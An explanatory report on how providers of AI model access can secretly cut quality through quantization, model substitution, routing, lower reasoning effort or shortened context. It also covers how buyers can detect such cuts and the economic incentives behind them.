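# Hidden quality cuts in AI model services: incentives, evidence and checks

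## What a buyer of AI model access pays for

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions, writes code and does other work by producing text. Most people and companies that use one don't run it themselves but send requests over the internet to a provider, a company that sells access to the model. Some providers trained the model they sell, while others run or resell access to a model that another company trained. The buyer sees the returned text and the bill, but very little of how the text was produced.

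Running a large model is expensive, and a provider can reduce the cost of each answer in several ways. It can store the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), substitute a smaller model, perhaps one trained to imitate the larger one (distillation), send some requests to a cheaper model (routing), or limit how much the model reasons before it answers. Engineers use all of these methods openly, often with little harm. Hidden degradation is an undisclosed change that lowers the quality of a service below what the provider promised or previously delivered. To recognise it, a buyer needs to know what the provider promised, which a price list specifies only in part.

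### From prompt to bill

Suppose a lawyer pastes 700 words of a contract into a program and asks for a critique. The provider's software first splits this prompt into tokens, the units a model reads and writes (short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks). According to Google's documentation, in a copy hosted by Apidog, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The lawyer's prompt is therefore roughly 1,000 tokens long.

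The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixed before the lawyer typed anything. The provider's machines use the weights and the prompt to compute how likely each token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*). The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. An answer of 1,400 words takes about 2,000 such rounds.

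Programmers who call a model from their own software, through an application programming interface (API), usually pay by the token. OpenAI uses this formula, with rates in dollars per million tokens:

charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Cached input costs less because the provider has recently processed the text and kept it ready. Without caching, the lawyer's query would cost the following at OpenAI's September 2026 list rates for its GPT-6 models.

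| Model | Input rate | Output rate | 1,000 tokens in, 2,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.022 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0011 |

The same exchange costs just under nine cents at the rates on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, $8 and $40. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI explains that higher effort doesn't change the price per token but can use more tokens. If the model used 8,000 tokens to work through the lawyer's question, on top of the 2,000 in the answer, all charged at the output rate, the Astra bill would rise from 11 cents to 51.

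The bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the rate for the named model. The rates in the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of a hundred. The invoice doesn't show which model weights were used.

Buyers can see less of what they get with a flat subscription, which buys an allowance of computation that only the provider can measure. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* lists a US price of $20 a month for the company's Claude chat service, with one usage limit for each five-hour period and another for each week. The company may add further limits at its discretion. The number of messages a subscriber can send within the limits depends on the messages' length and on the model. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, or 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna.

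### One prompt, many answers

Because the software picks tokens randomly, sending the same prompt twice will usually produce two different texts. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the answer should repeat exactly.

In practice, the same request often gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to how busy the server is. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size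 of the batch can change the order of its additions. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*.

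So a buyer who gets a strange answer today, or a different one from yesterday, has learned almost nothing about whether the provider changed the model. What characterises a model is its output distribution: the probabilities it gives to all possible answers to a prompt. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write this as P(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. The advertised model has one such distribution, P_spec, and the service that the buyer actually reaches has another, P_actual. In their formulation a provider is honest if

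P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that the buyer might send.

Taken literally, this equation is too strict. Rounding alone moves the probabilities slightly with the load on the server, so a usable standard has to allow for some drift. The equation is also impossible to check in full, because the number of possible 250-token answers with Llama 3's vocabulary has nearly 1,300 digits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin point out that real language puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each position. This makes the problem tractable, but an outsider can still only collect samples and infer the rest.

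### Developers, hosts and resellers

What P_spec is, and who can know it, depends on who is selling.

A developer sells access to a model it trained itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so each company decides what its model names refer to. Buyers have no independent copy to compare the service with, only the developer's documentation and a record of how the service behaved earlier.

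A host runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. By using the model's name, the host promises answers from those weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin observe that users assume a third-party service to be exactly equivalent to the original model. Buyers who can afford the hardware can run the published weights themselves as a reference copy, but most users cannot run the largest models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and must use a host.

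Many hosts may sell the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers visible on the routing service AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The paper also distinguishes three things a model name can refer to. A checkpoint is one exact set of released weights, a variant is a named version, such as a dated release or one tuned to follow instructions, and a family is the whole group of related models. A host that advertises "DeepSeek" names only the family, so it promises much less than a host that advertises the dated release DeepSeek-R1-0528.

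A reseller sells access to another provider's model through its own address. Some resellers have the developer's approval. Amazon's cloud business offers Claude under the same model names as Anthropic's own API, according to AWS's *Available models*, and in 2025 Anthropic's *Choosing a model* told customers that versions with the same date were identical on all platforms. Other resellers have no such approval. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for services that sell access to private models on the reseller's own credentials, often in countries that the developer does not serve, and do not publicly document where the requests go. The seller is typically an individual rather than a registered company. A reseller promises to pass each request to the model it names, and the buyer has to trust the reseller to do so and the developer to serve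 the model properly.

The useful unit to test is therefore the endpoint, meaning one model as offered by one provider at one network address, rather than the model itself. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) specifies an endpoint by provider, model, product version, numerical precision, decoding method (how the software picks tokens) and region. Li and colleagues add price, speed, reliability, the length of text the service accepts and the time of measurement. Time matters because an endpoint that matched its reference in March may not match it in June.

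### Fixed versions and moving names

Some model names always refer to the same version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and an improved version gets a new ID. Older IDs include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Newer ones, such as claude-opus-5, have no date but are also fixed. The company says many people misunderstand this.

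Other names can refer to different models over time. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version, and the auto-updated aliases in Google Cloud's *Model versions* always point to the latest stable Gemini model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four releases or updates of chat-latest between May and August 2026, each with advice to use a different model for production work. OpenAI also adjusts the price of two of its specialist aliases when the underlying model changes. ChatGPT offers both fixed and changing names. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, customers who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically when it arrived, while those who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. A model can also be updated under a name that doesn't suggest it will change, as happened with GPT-5.5 Instant, for which OpenAI announced an update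 on 28 May 2026.

A model's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its weights stay the same, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in what users see. In February 2026 OpenAI told API customers that it had reworked its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. A promise to keep the weights fixed therefore does not guarantee that the buyer will keep getting the same distribution of outputs.

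### What counts as hidden degradation

Hidden degradation is a change that lowers quality, that the provider does not disclose to the buyer, and that departs from a promise or from earlier service. A shift in the output distribution does not by itself show that quality fell, because a model can answer differently without answering worse. A buyer who chooses a model name that includes "latest" has agreed to changes, but hardly to an unannounced decline in quality.

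A host may sell a cheaper "Turbo" version of a model, stored at lower precision, beside the standard one. Its answers may well be worse, but the buyer can read the label. Gao, Wang and Yu likewise do not penalise a host that discloses quantization in the product's name, only one that serves materially different outputs under the same name with no notice on the price page. The same reasoning applies to disclosed switching between models. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 queries flagged by its safeguards often go to less capable models. OpenAI states that a customer on the $200 ChatGPT plan who exhausts the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drops to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. It is vaguer about the ordinary thinking limits, saying that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", and a buyer could fairly ask for more detail.

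A software bug is harder to classify. On 13 March 2026, eight days after GPT-5.4 went on sale, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a small bug in how the model processed images, and that quality might improve for some uses. While the bug lasted, some customers who sent images were probably getting worse answers than the product was meant to give, and the changelog had not warned them. The bug therefore met the three conditions for hidden degradation until the notice appeared, although it was minor and presumably unintended.

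Suppose a host has been serving an open-weight model at the published 16-bit precision and switches to 8 bits without telling buyers. The service now differs from both the published weights and what the host served before. The change counts as degradation only if the answers got worse at the buyer's tasks. If they did not, the buyer has lost little, though the host has still withheld something a careful buyer would want to know.

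The clearest case is model substitution, in which a reseller advertises an expensive model but forwards requests to a cheap one. This breaks the reseller's promise whatever the quality of the output. Quality normally falls too, because the substitute is normally the weaker model.

None of the three conditions depends on the provider's intent. Cai and colleagues note that a provider might substitute a model to raise its profit, or because the right one is overloaded and a neighbouring version has spare capacity. They hold that the second motive may be benign, but that an undisclosed swap still breaks the implicit contract. A reseller may itself be the victim of a supplier further up the chain. If a deliberate precision cut and a configuration mistake leave the same numbers on the server, they produce the same output distribution, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues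 use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold as one model has the fingerprint of another, but add that the term does not establish what the operator intended.

Evidence of intent has to come from inside the company, and outsiders seldom get it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers asked several providers about suspected changes at their endpoints. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

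## How a provider can make each answer cheaper

Much of a provider's cost per answer is chip time, because the chips running the model must go through its weights again for every token. Some ways of saving chip time risk making the answers worse, while others only make the software more efficient and should not change the answers.

### Quantization

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and quantization rounds each one to a coarser scale. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the simplest version. For a group of neighbouring weights, with b bits for each:

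step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

stored number = (weight − smallest weight) ÷ step, rounded to the nearest whole number

To use a weight, the chip multiplies the stored number by the step size and adds the smallest weight in the group. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the scale has 15 steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.137 lies 8.74 steps above the smallest, rounds to 9, and comes back as 0.15. With eight bits there are 255 steps of about 0.003, and the same weight comes back as 0.138. These rounding errors slightly shift the probabilities of possible next tokens. More careful methods use sample text to adjust the weights so that the errors affect the model's output less.

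A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Kurtić and colleagues measured how these reductions affected Llama 3.1 70B on 80 GB A100 chips when the server handled one code-completion request at a time.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Chips | Seconds per answer | Answers per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 2 | 50.7 | 20 |
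| 8 | 70 GB | 1 | 54.3 | 37 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 1 | 35.0 | 57 |

At 8 bits, one chip did the work of two at nearly the same speed. The 4-bit version was faster because the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and there was less to fetch. On a busy server, many requests share each fetch, so arithmetic matters more relative to memory. There the 8-bit version handled 1.87 times as many requests as the 16-bit version, while the 4-bit version handled 1.64 times as many.

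Chips also have to hold working data for each conversation, so total memory use falls by a somewhat smaller percentage than the memory used for weights. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), peak memory for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 148 GB at 16 bits to 54 GB at 4 bits.

Quality usually falls very little at 8 bits. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models and found one common 8-bit format effectively lossless. In *Sable* (2026), two 8-bit versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model lost at most 0.2 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.4 on school mathematics. Results at 4 bits vary more. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit Llama 70B scored 40.6 on a set of difficult academic tests, while the original scored 41.7. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues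 measured 4-bit losses of 1.7 points for an 8-billion-weight Llama and 0.9 for a Mistral model.

The number of bits alone is a poor guide to quality. The Finnish study's Llama model answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% in an 8-bit setup. Kübler and colleagues saw a 4-bit Llama 70B's score fall from 57% to 18%, and concluded that the serving software probably had a bug, since the same file did much better in another program. They also tested leaving the weights unchanged but storing a conversation's working data and doing part of the calculation at 8 bits. This lowered the 8-billion-weight Llama's score by 0.8 points, more than 8-bit weights did. A host that does this could still truthfully advertise 16-bit weights.

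### How an average hides larger losses

If 5% of a test's questions involve very long documents, and quantization lowers scores by 20 points on only those questions, the average falls by 1 point. Someone who mostly works with long documents would see a drop close to 20 points.

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models on a mix of tasks with long inputs or long answers. The 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average, while three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The largest drop was 59 points, for Llama 3.1 70B on finding facts planted in long texts in 26 languages. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size quantized by the same method, gained 0.6 points on that task. Losses in other languages were up to five times as large as in English.

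Long tasks are also vulnerable because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a code editor) must get 150 steps right in a row. If the error rate per step rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the share of tasks it finishes falls from 86% to 64%. A test of single steps would show a loss of only 0.2 percentage points.

Agents can recover from many mistakes, but published results on long programming tasks still show large losses at very low precision. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) compares versions of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model. One 3-bit version scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, close to the original's 97.7%. But on DeepSWE, where a task takes about 150 tool calls, it solved 29 of 113 tasks, while the 16-bit original solved about 46. Versions near 4 bits came much closer to the original, and one matched it. Kim then built a different 3-bit version,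 calibrated on records of the original model doing agent work, which solved 47 tasks to the original's 44. Kim made only one attempt per task, so the three-task lead could easily be chance, but the result suggests that 3 bits can be enough if the quantization preserves the behaviour the task needs.

An agent's ability to recover from failed tool calls can hide damage from quantization. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer service tasks. Quantizing Google's Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits barely changed its success rate on telecom tasks, which went from 66.7% to 65.4%. But the share of its tool calls that were for tools it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. This had little effect on the success rate because the test allows ten failed calls per task. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap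 between the versions grew to 16.7 percentage points. This kind of damage was significant in only two of the ten combinations of model and task they tried, and 8-bit weights did not cause it in the telecom tasks.

Quantization hurts performance on hard reasoning problems more than on general questions. In Lian, Krichene and colleagues' *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model solved 23 of 30 competition problems at 16 bits and 15 after plain rounding to 4 bits, while its average score on general tests rose slightly. With more careful 4-bit methods, it solved 21 to 24. Quantized models also tended to write longer reasoning, by an average of about 4% to 43% for a 30-billion-weight model, depending on the 4-bit method. The extra reasoning reduces the provider's saving, and a buyer who pays by the token pays for it.

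A buyer would rarely notice any of this from reading answers. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the output of 8-bit models from that of the original models, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

### A smaller or distilled model

Replacing the model with a smaller one saves much more than rounding its weights. On one type of chip, Kurtić and colleagues got 18 code completions per dollar from Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, 57 from the same model at 4 bits, and 183 from Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. On difficult academic tests, the 4-bit version scored about 1 point below the 16-bit 70B model, and the 8B model scored 14 points below it.

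Distillation can narrow the gap. A developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many questions, then trains a smaller student model to produce similar answers. The student can pick up the teacher's style and its way of setting out a problem. But it has fewer weights in which to store facts and skills, and its training covers only the kinds of question the teacher answered.

Using a smaller model can lower scores much more on hard problems than on standard ones. Kurtić and colleagues tested several Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. From the 32-billion-weight model to the 1.5-billion-weight one, scores fell from 95% to 85% on a broad set of mathematics problems, from 64% to 35% on graduate-level science, and from 70% to 30% on a hard mathematics competition. A buyer who tried only a few standard problems might think the two models were nearly equal.

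Developers can also distil a model after deleting part of it. Kübler and colleagues tested a Llama 8B that had been pruned, meaning that some of its weights were set to zero, and then distilled. Its score fell by 2.6 points on average, but 21% of the test questions flipped, meaning that the result changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The average drop is much smaller because many flips were from wrong to right.

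Hallie (2026), who works for Anthropic, recommends in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that programmers use the company's smaller models for routine edits they can describe precisely. The larger models are better with ambiguous requests, unfamiliar fields and subtle bugs, where a smaller model may be confidently wrong however much background the user provides.

A substitution therefore shows up mainly on hard tasks, and a buyer needs answers from the promised model for comparison. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models gave their family name and developer, which a smaller model from the same family shares, but correctly answered questions about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time.

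### Routing

Software called a router reads each query and decides whether a large or a small model answers it. If a share p of queries goes to the small model, then

average cost = p × cost of small model + (1 − p) × cost of large model

Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much per query as the large one and receives 60% of the queries. The average cost per query is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46 times that of the large model, a saving of 54%, minus the small cost of running the router.

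*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a router that always picked a suitable model could match the best single model at 85% lower cost. Real routers can pick the wrong model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) summarises results for RouteLLM, a router trained on people's preferences between answers. At one setting, RouteLLM cut costs by a factor of 3.7 on a chat test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On school mathematics, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.5 and kept 87% of GPT-4's score.

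Misrouted queries are a small share of the total, but they can be the ones that matter most. Suppose a router sends 600 of 1,000 queries to the small model, and 30 of those are hard. If the large model would answer 80% of the hard ones correctly and the small model answers 40%, the buyer gets 12 more wrong answers, about 1% of all queries. Using a model at a tenth of the price saves about ten cents on the lawyer's 11-cent contract review, but a missed clause could cost the client far more.

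Commercial routers are not good at recognising hard queries. Wang, White and colleagues tested six of them in 14 settings for *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026). None was more accurate than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst was more than 10 points less accurate. In every setting, the link between a query's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model was weak or absent.

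Wang and colleagues trace this partly to router designers' goal of getting the most correct answers per dollar. In the statistical model they use, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − θ)). If a strong model has ability 2 and a weak one has ability 0, the strong model's chance of success is 46 percentage points higher at difficulty 1 but only 4 points higher at difficulty 5, where both usually fail. A router designed to get the most correct answers for its budget therefore sends the hardest questions to the weak model. That is reasonable for the average score, but a buyer may have chosen the expensive model specifically for those questions.

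The same goal gives a provider reason to use the strong model on queries with short answers, since these cost little to answer. When Wang and colleagues gave the strong model only the fifth of queries with the shortest answers, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than when it got the hardest fifth, but the price was 1.5% as high. Queries with longer answers tend to be harder.

Customers choose these products knowingly, but a provider could use the same software without telling anyone. Some answers would then come from the promised model and others from the cheap one, so quality would be uneven. Quality varies between queries anyway, so customers would find this harder to recognise than a full replacement.

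### Less work from the same model

An answer depends on the model's input as well as its weights. A provider can leave the weights unchanged and alter the input by adding an instruction or removing part of the text. The buyer then gets the right model but with a worse input.

According to Hallie, the model receives the reasoning effort level as an input alongside the prompt, and training determines how it responds to each level. At low effort, Claude reads fewer files, runs fewer checks and hands the task back to the user sooner. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* states that the model is less capable on harder tasks at low and medium effort.

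Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for the same model at five levels.

| Effort | Score on the firm's index | Output tokens for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million |

Going from max to high cuts token use by more than half and lowers the score by 2 points. Going from medium to low cuts it by another 43% and lowers the score by 9 points. Artificial Analysis puts the average price of a task at $6.24 on the highest setting and $1.42 on the lowest.

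GPT-6 Astra's default effort level is medium. Anthropic also applies a default when an API customer doesn't set a level. If a provider lowers its default, the model does less work for every customer who relied on it, even though the weights are the same. API customers who keep records might notice fewer output tokens on their bills, but subscribers to a chat service may notice only that answers are faster and shallower.

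A provider can also save money by shortening the model's input. In a chat, the provider normally sends the model the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model processes 105,000 input tokens over 20 turns. Keeping only the latest five turns reduces this to 45,000, a saving of 57%. The model then has no access to an instruction from the first turn, and may contradict it without any sign that something is missing. Similarly, if the provider cuts off the end of a long document, the model can't use anything in that part.

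ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a model's scores can fall when it loses earlier context. In this test a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games as it plays. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the effort level, when it carried forward only the notes it wrote. Its scores were between 96.7% and 99.9% across all effort levels when the system preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The games depend unusually heavily on memory, so the gap would be smaller in most conversations.

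The test also shows that these cuts don't always save money. The runs with preserved reasoning cost less at every effort level, and in the notes-only setup, low effort cost more than max effort ($38,166 versus $26,098). A model that does less work at each step may need more steps.

Dropping history can also interfere with caching, which works only if a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. Deleting old messages changes the beginning, so the provider may have to process the remaining text again. For this reason, OpenAI's agent software only adds to the end of a conversation, according to the company's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026).

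A provider can also shorten the output by adding an instruction such as "be brief" to the hidden text that precedes the user's message. If the lawyer's answer shrinks from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens, the output cost halves. Many readers would welcome a shorter answer, but this one might leave out the fourth problem with the contract, or the reasoning the lawyer would need to check the other three. A hard limit on output tokens is cruder because it stops the text mid-sentence. The buyer can see that an answer is short but can't see the reason.

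### Savings designed to leave the answers unchanged

In July 2026, OpenAI described large savings of a different kind. It used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. Better distribution of requests among machines saved more, though OpenAI gives no figure. In principle, none of this changes the model's calculation.

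Speculative decoding uses a smaller model without changing the larger model's output distribution. The small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than producing them one by one. If the large model gives a proposed token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q, the standard rule accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, the software picks a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the large model did.

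Suppose a contract clause could continue with "shall" or "may". The large model gives each a probability of 50%, while the draft model gives "shall" 60% and "may" 40%. When the draft model proposes "shall", the software accepts it five times out of six, so "shall" appears 60% × 5/6 = 50% of the time. The software always accepts "may" and replaces each rejected "shall" with "may", so "may" appears 40% + 10% = 50% of the time. A poor draft model slows the process but doesn't make the answers worse. OpenAI improved its draft model and raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

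In practice, even these methods change some answers, because of the rounding differences that make identical requests produce different results. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with nothing changed, then with different software, on one chip instead of eight, and on an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of test answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of the original because about as many switched each way. A faulty kernel could do real harm, and OpenAI uses software to check for such errors. Its account does not include quality scores from before and after the changes.

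The table below compares the methods. The savings come from the examples and measurements above, and a provider can combine several methods.

| Method | Example of saving | Typical effect on quality | Would a buyer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | About 45% per answer | Usually under 1 point | Hardly ever |
| 4-bit quantization | About 65% per answer | Often 0 to 3 points on average; sometimes far more on long or hard tasks | Rarely on short tasks |
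| Smaller or distilled model | About 90% per answer | Small on routine work, large on hard problems | On hard tasks, with the promised model for comparison |
| Routing | 54% on average | Concentrated in misrouted queries | Uneven quality, hard to attribute |
| Lower reasoning effort | 77% per task, from max to low | 14 index points for GPT-6 Astra | Faster answers, fewer billed tokens |
| Shorter context or dropped history | 57% of input tokens | Severe if the missing text matters | When the model overlooks something the user supplied |
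| Brevity instructions | Half the output cost if length halves | Less detail and explanation | The length is visible, the instruction is not |
| Faster kernels | 20% of serving costs | None intended | Perhaps faster answers |
| Speculative decoding | Over 15% more efficient generation from a better draft model | None intended | Perhaps faster answers |

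## When cutting quality pays

Whether a provider gains from hiding a quality cut depends on how much the cut saves, how likely buyers are to find out, and how much business the provider would lose if they did. Economists worked out most of this reasoning between 1970 and 1981, using examples such as used cars, repairs and hamburgers.

### What buyers can judge for themselves

Buyers can inspect some goods, such as clothes, before paying, but can judge others, such as wine, only by using them (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third group, credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example, because the owner of a car that runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

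Buyers can check only part of what they get from a model service. They can see the price before they buy, and after a few weeks they know how fast the answers arrive and how often the service fails. A programmer can also run the code that the model wrote. But a lawyer who asks a model to critique a contract can't tell whether it missed a clause, and may find out only when the client ends up in a dispute. Even a programmer who sees the code fail doesn't know whether the promised model would have got it right. Most buyers have to trust the provider about which weights it runs, at what precision, and how much reasoning the model does.

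According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), the 1973 argument depends on two features of these markets. The seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, and it is cheaper for one firm to do both the diagnosis and the work. A provider with a router is in the same position as a garage, since it decides which model a question needs and profits from the decision.

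*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) lists three ways such a seller can take advantage of a customer, all of which have counterparts in AI model services. The seller undertreats if it sends a hard question to a small model. It overcharges if it sends an easy question to the small model and the buyer pays for the large one, even though the answer may be good. It would be overtreating if it ran and billed for 8,000 tokens of reasoning on a question that needed 500.

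Their survey finds that a market can keep experts honest if several conditions hold. One is that customers can verify which treatment they received, or that a liability rule protects them from an inadequate one. Every study in the survey assumed one or the other. Verification is the reason for the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. A model service has no such part to hand over, and a buyer who can't prove that an answer was inadequate gets little from a liability rule.

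### Different quality at the same price

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how badly a market can work when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In the paper's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. At any lower price, owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either, and the average car on offer is still worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

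Hosts that sell the same open-weight model face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a million tokens cost $1.00 to serve at 16 bits and $0.55 at 8 bits. A host that quietly uses 8 bits can charge $0.80 and earn 25 cents. A host that serves the published 16-bit weights loses 20 cents at that price. If it charges more, it loses the buyers who see the same model name on both offers and pick the cheaper one. Eventually no one may offer the 16-bit version, although some buyers would have paid for it. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the cheated buyers lose.

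Buyers in this example would usually lose very little quality at 8 bits. But hosts face the same pressure to make more harmful cuts, because a host that goes down to 4 bits can undercut one that stays at 8.

Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who sell cars of fixed quality, a provider can change the quality of what it serves from one hour to the next. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses this kind of problem, in which one party pays another for an action that the payer can't see. The payer sees only a result, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. In one of the paper's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The owner can tie the repairman's pay to the running time, but a machine may break early through bad luck, and a repairman who dislikes risk will want some protection against that. With the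 paper's numbers, the best compromise gets the owner half the effort they would get by watching the work.

A buyer of tokens is in a weaker position than the machine's owner because the price per token is the same whether the answer is good or bad. That pricing gives the provider no reason to keep quality up. Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about the hidden action, even if imperfect, can make both sides better off if the contract uses it. This is the basis for contracts that tie payment to test results. Most buyers have no such contract, so their main defence is to stop buying.

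### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a firm keep its promises. They assumed the strongest form of that threat, in which customers tell each other everything at no cost and a firm that cheats one of them loses all its future sales of the product. They also assumed that no court enforces the promises and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake.

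Even under these conditions, a firm that sells at the competitive price always cheats. That price only just covers its costs, so it loses no future profit by cheating. Customers can rely on the firm only if they pay it enough above cost that its future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

Real customers don't learn everything, and some stay whatever they learn. A simple condition allows for this. Suppose an honest provider earns a margin m each month, and cheating would add a saving s. It values a dollar next month at d dollars today. If it cheats, buyers find out with probability p in that month, and it then loses a share L of its business for good. Its future honest business is worth

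dm + d²m + d³m + … = dm ÷ (1 − d)

and by cheating for a month it can expect to lose pL times that amount. Honesty therefore pays if

pL ≥ s(1 − d) ÷ (md)

The result is the same for a provider that plans to cheat every month, as long as the savings shrink in proportion to the business. If discovery is certain and every customer leaves, so that p and L are both 1, the result reduces to Klein and Leffler's condition. Under that condition, at an interest rate of 5% per period, cheating pays only if the profit from one period of cheating is more than 21 times the profit from one honest period.

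Suppose a provider has $80 of costs for every $100 of sales, so m is 20. If a precision cut would save it $30 and d is 0.99, equivalent to an interest rate of about 13% a year, then pL must be at least 30 × 0.01 ÷ (20 × 0.99), or about 1.5% a month, to deter the cut. If the provider would lose half its business when exposed, a 3% monthly chance of discovery is enough, which means being caught about once in three years of cheating.

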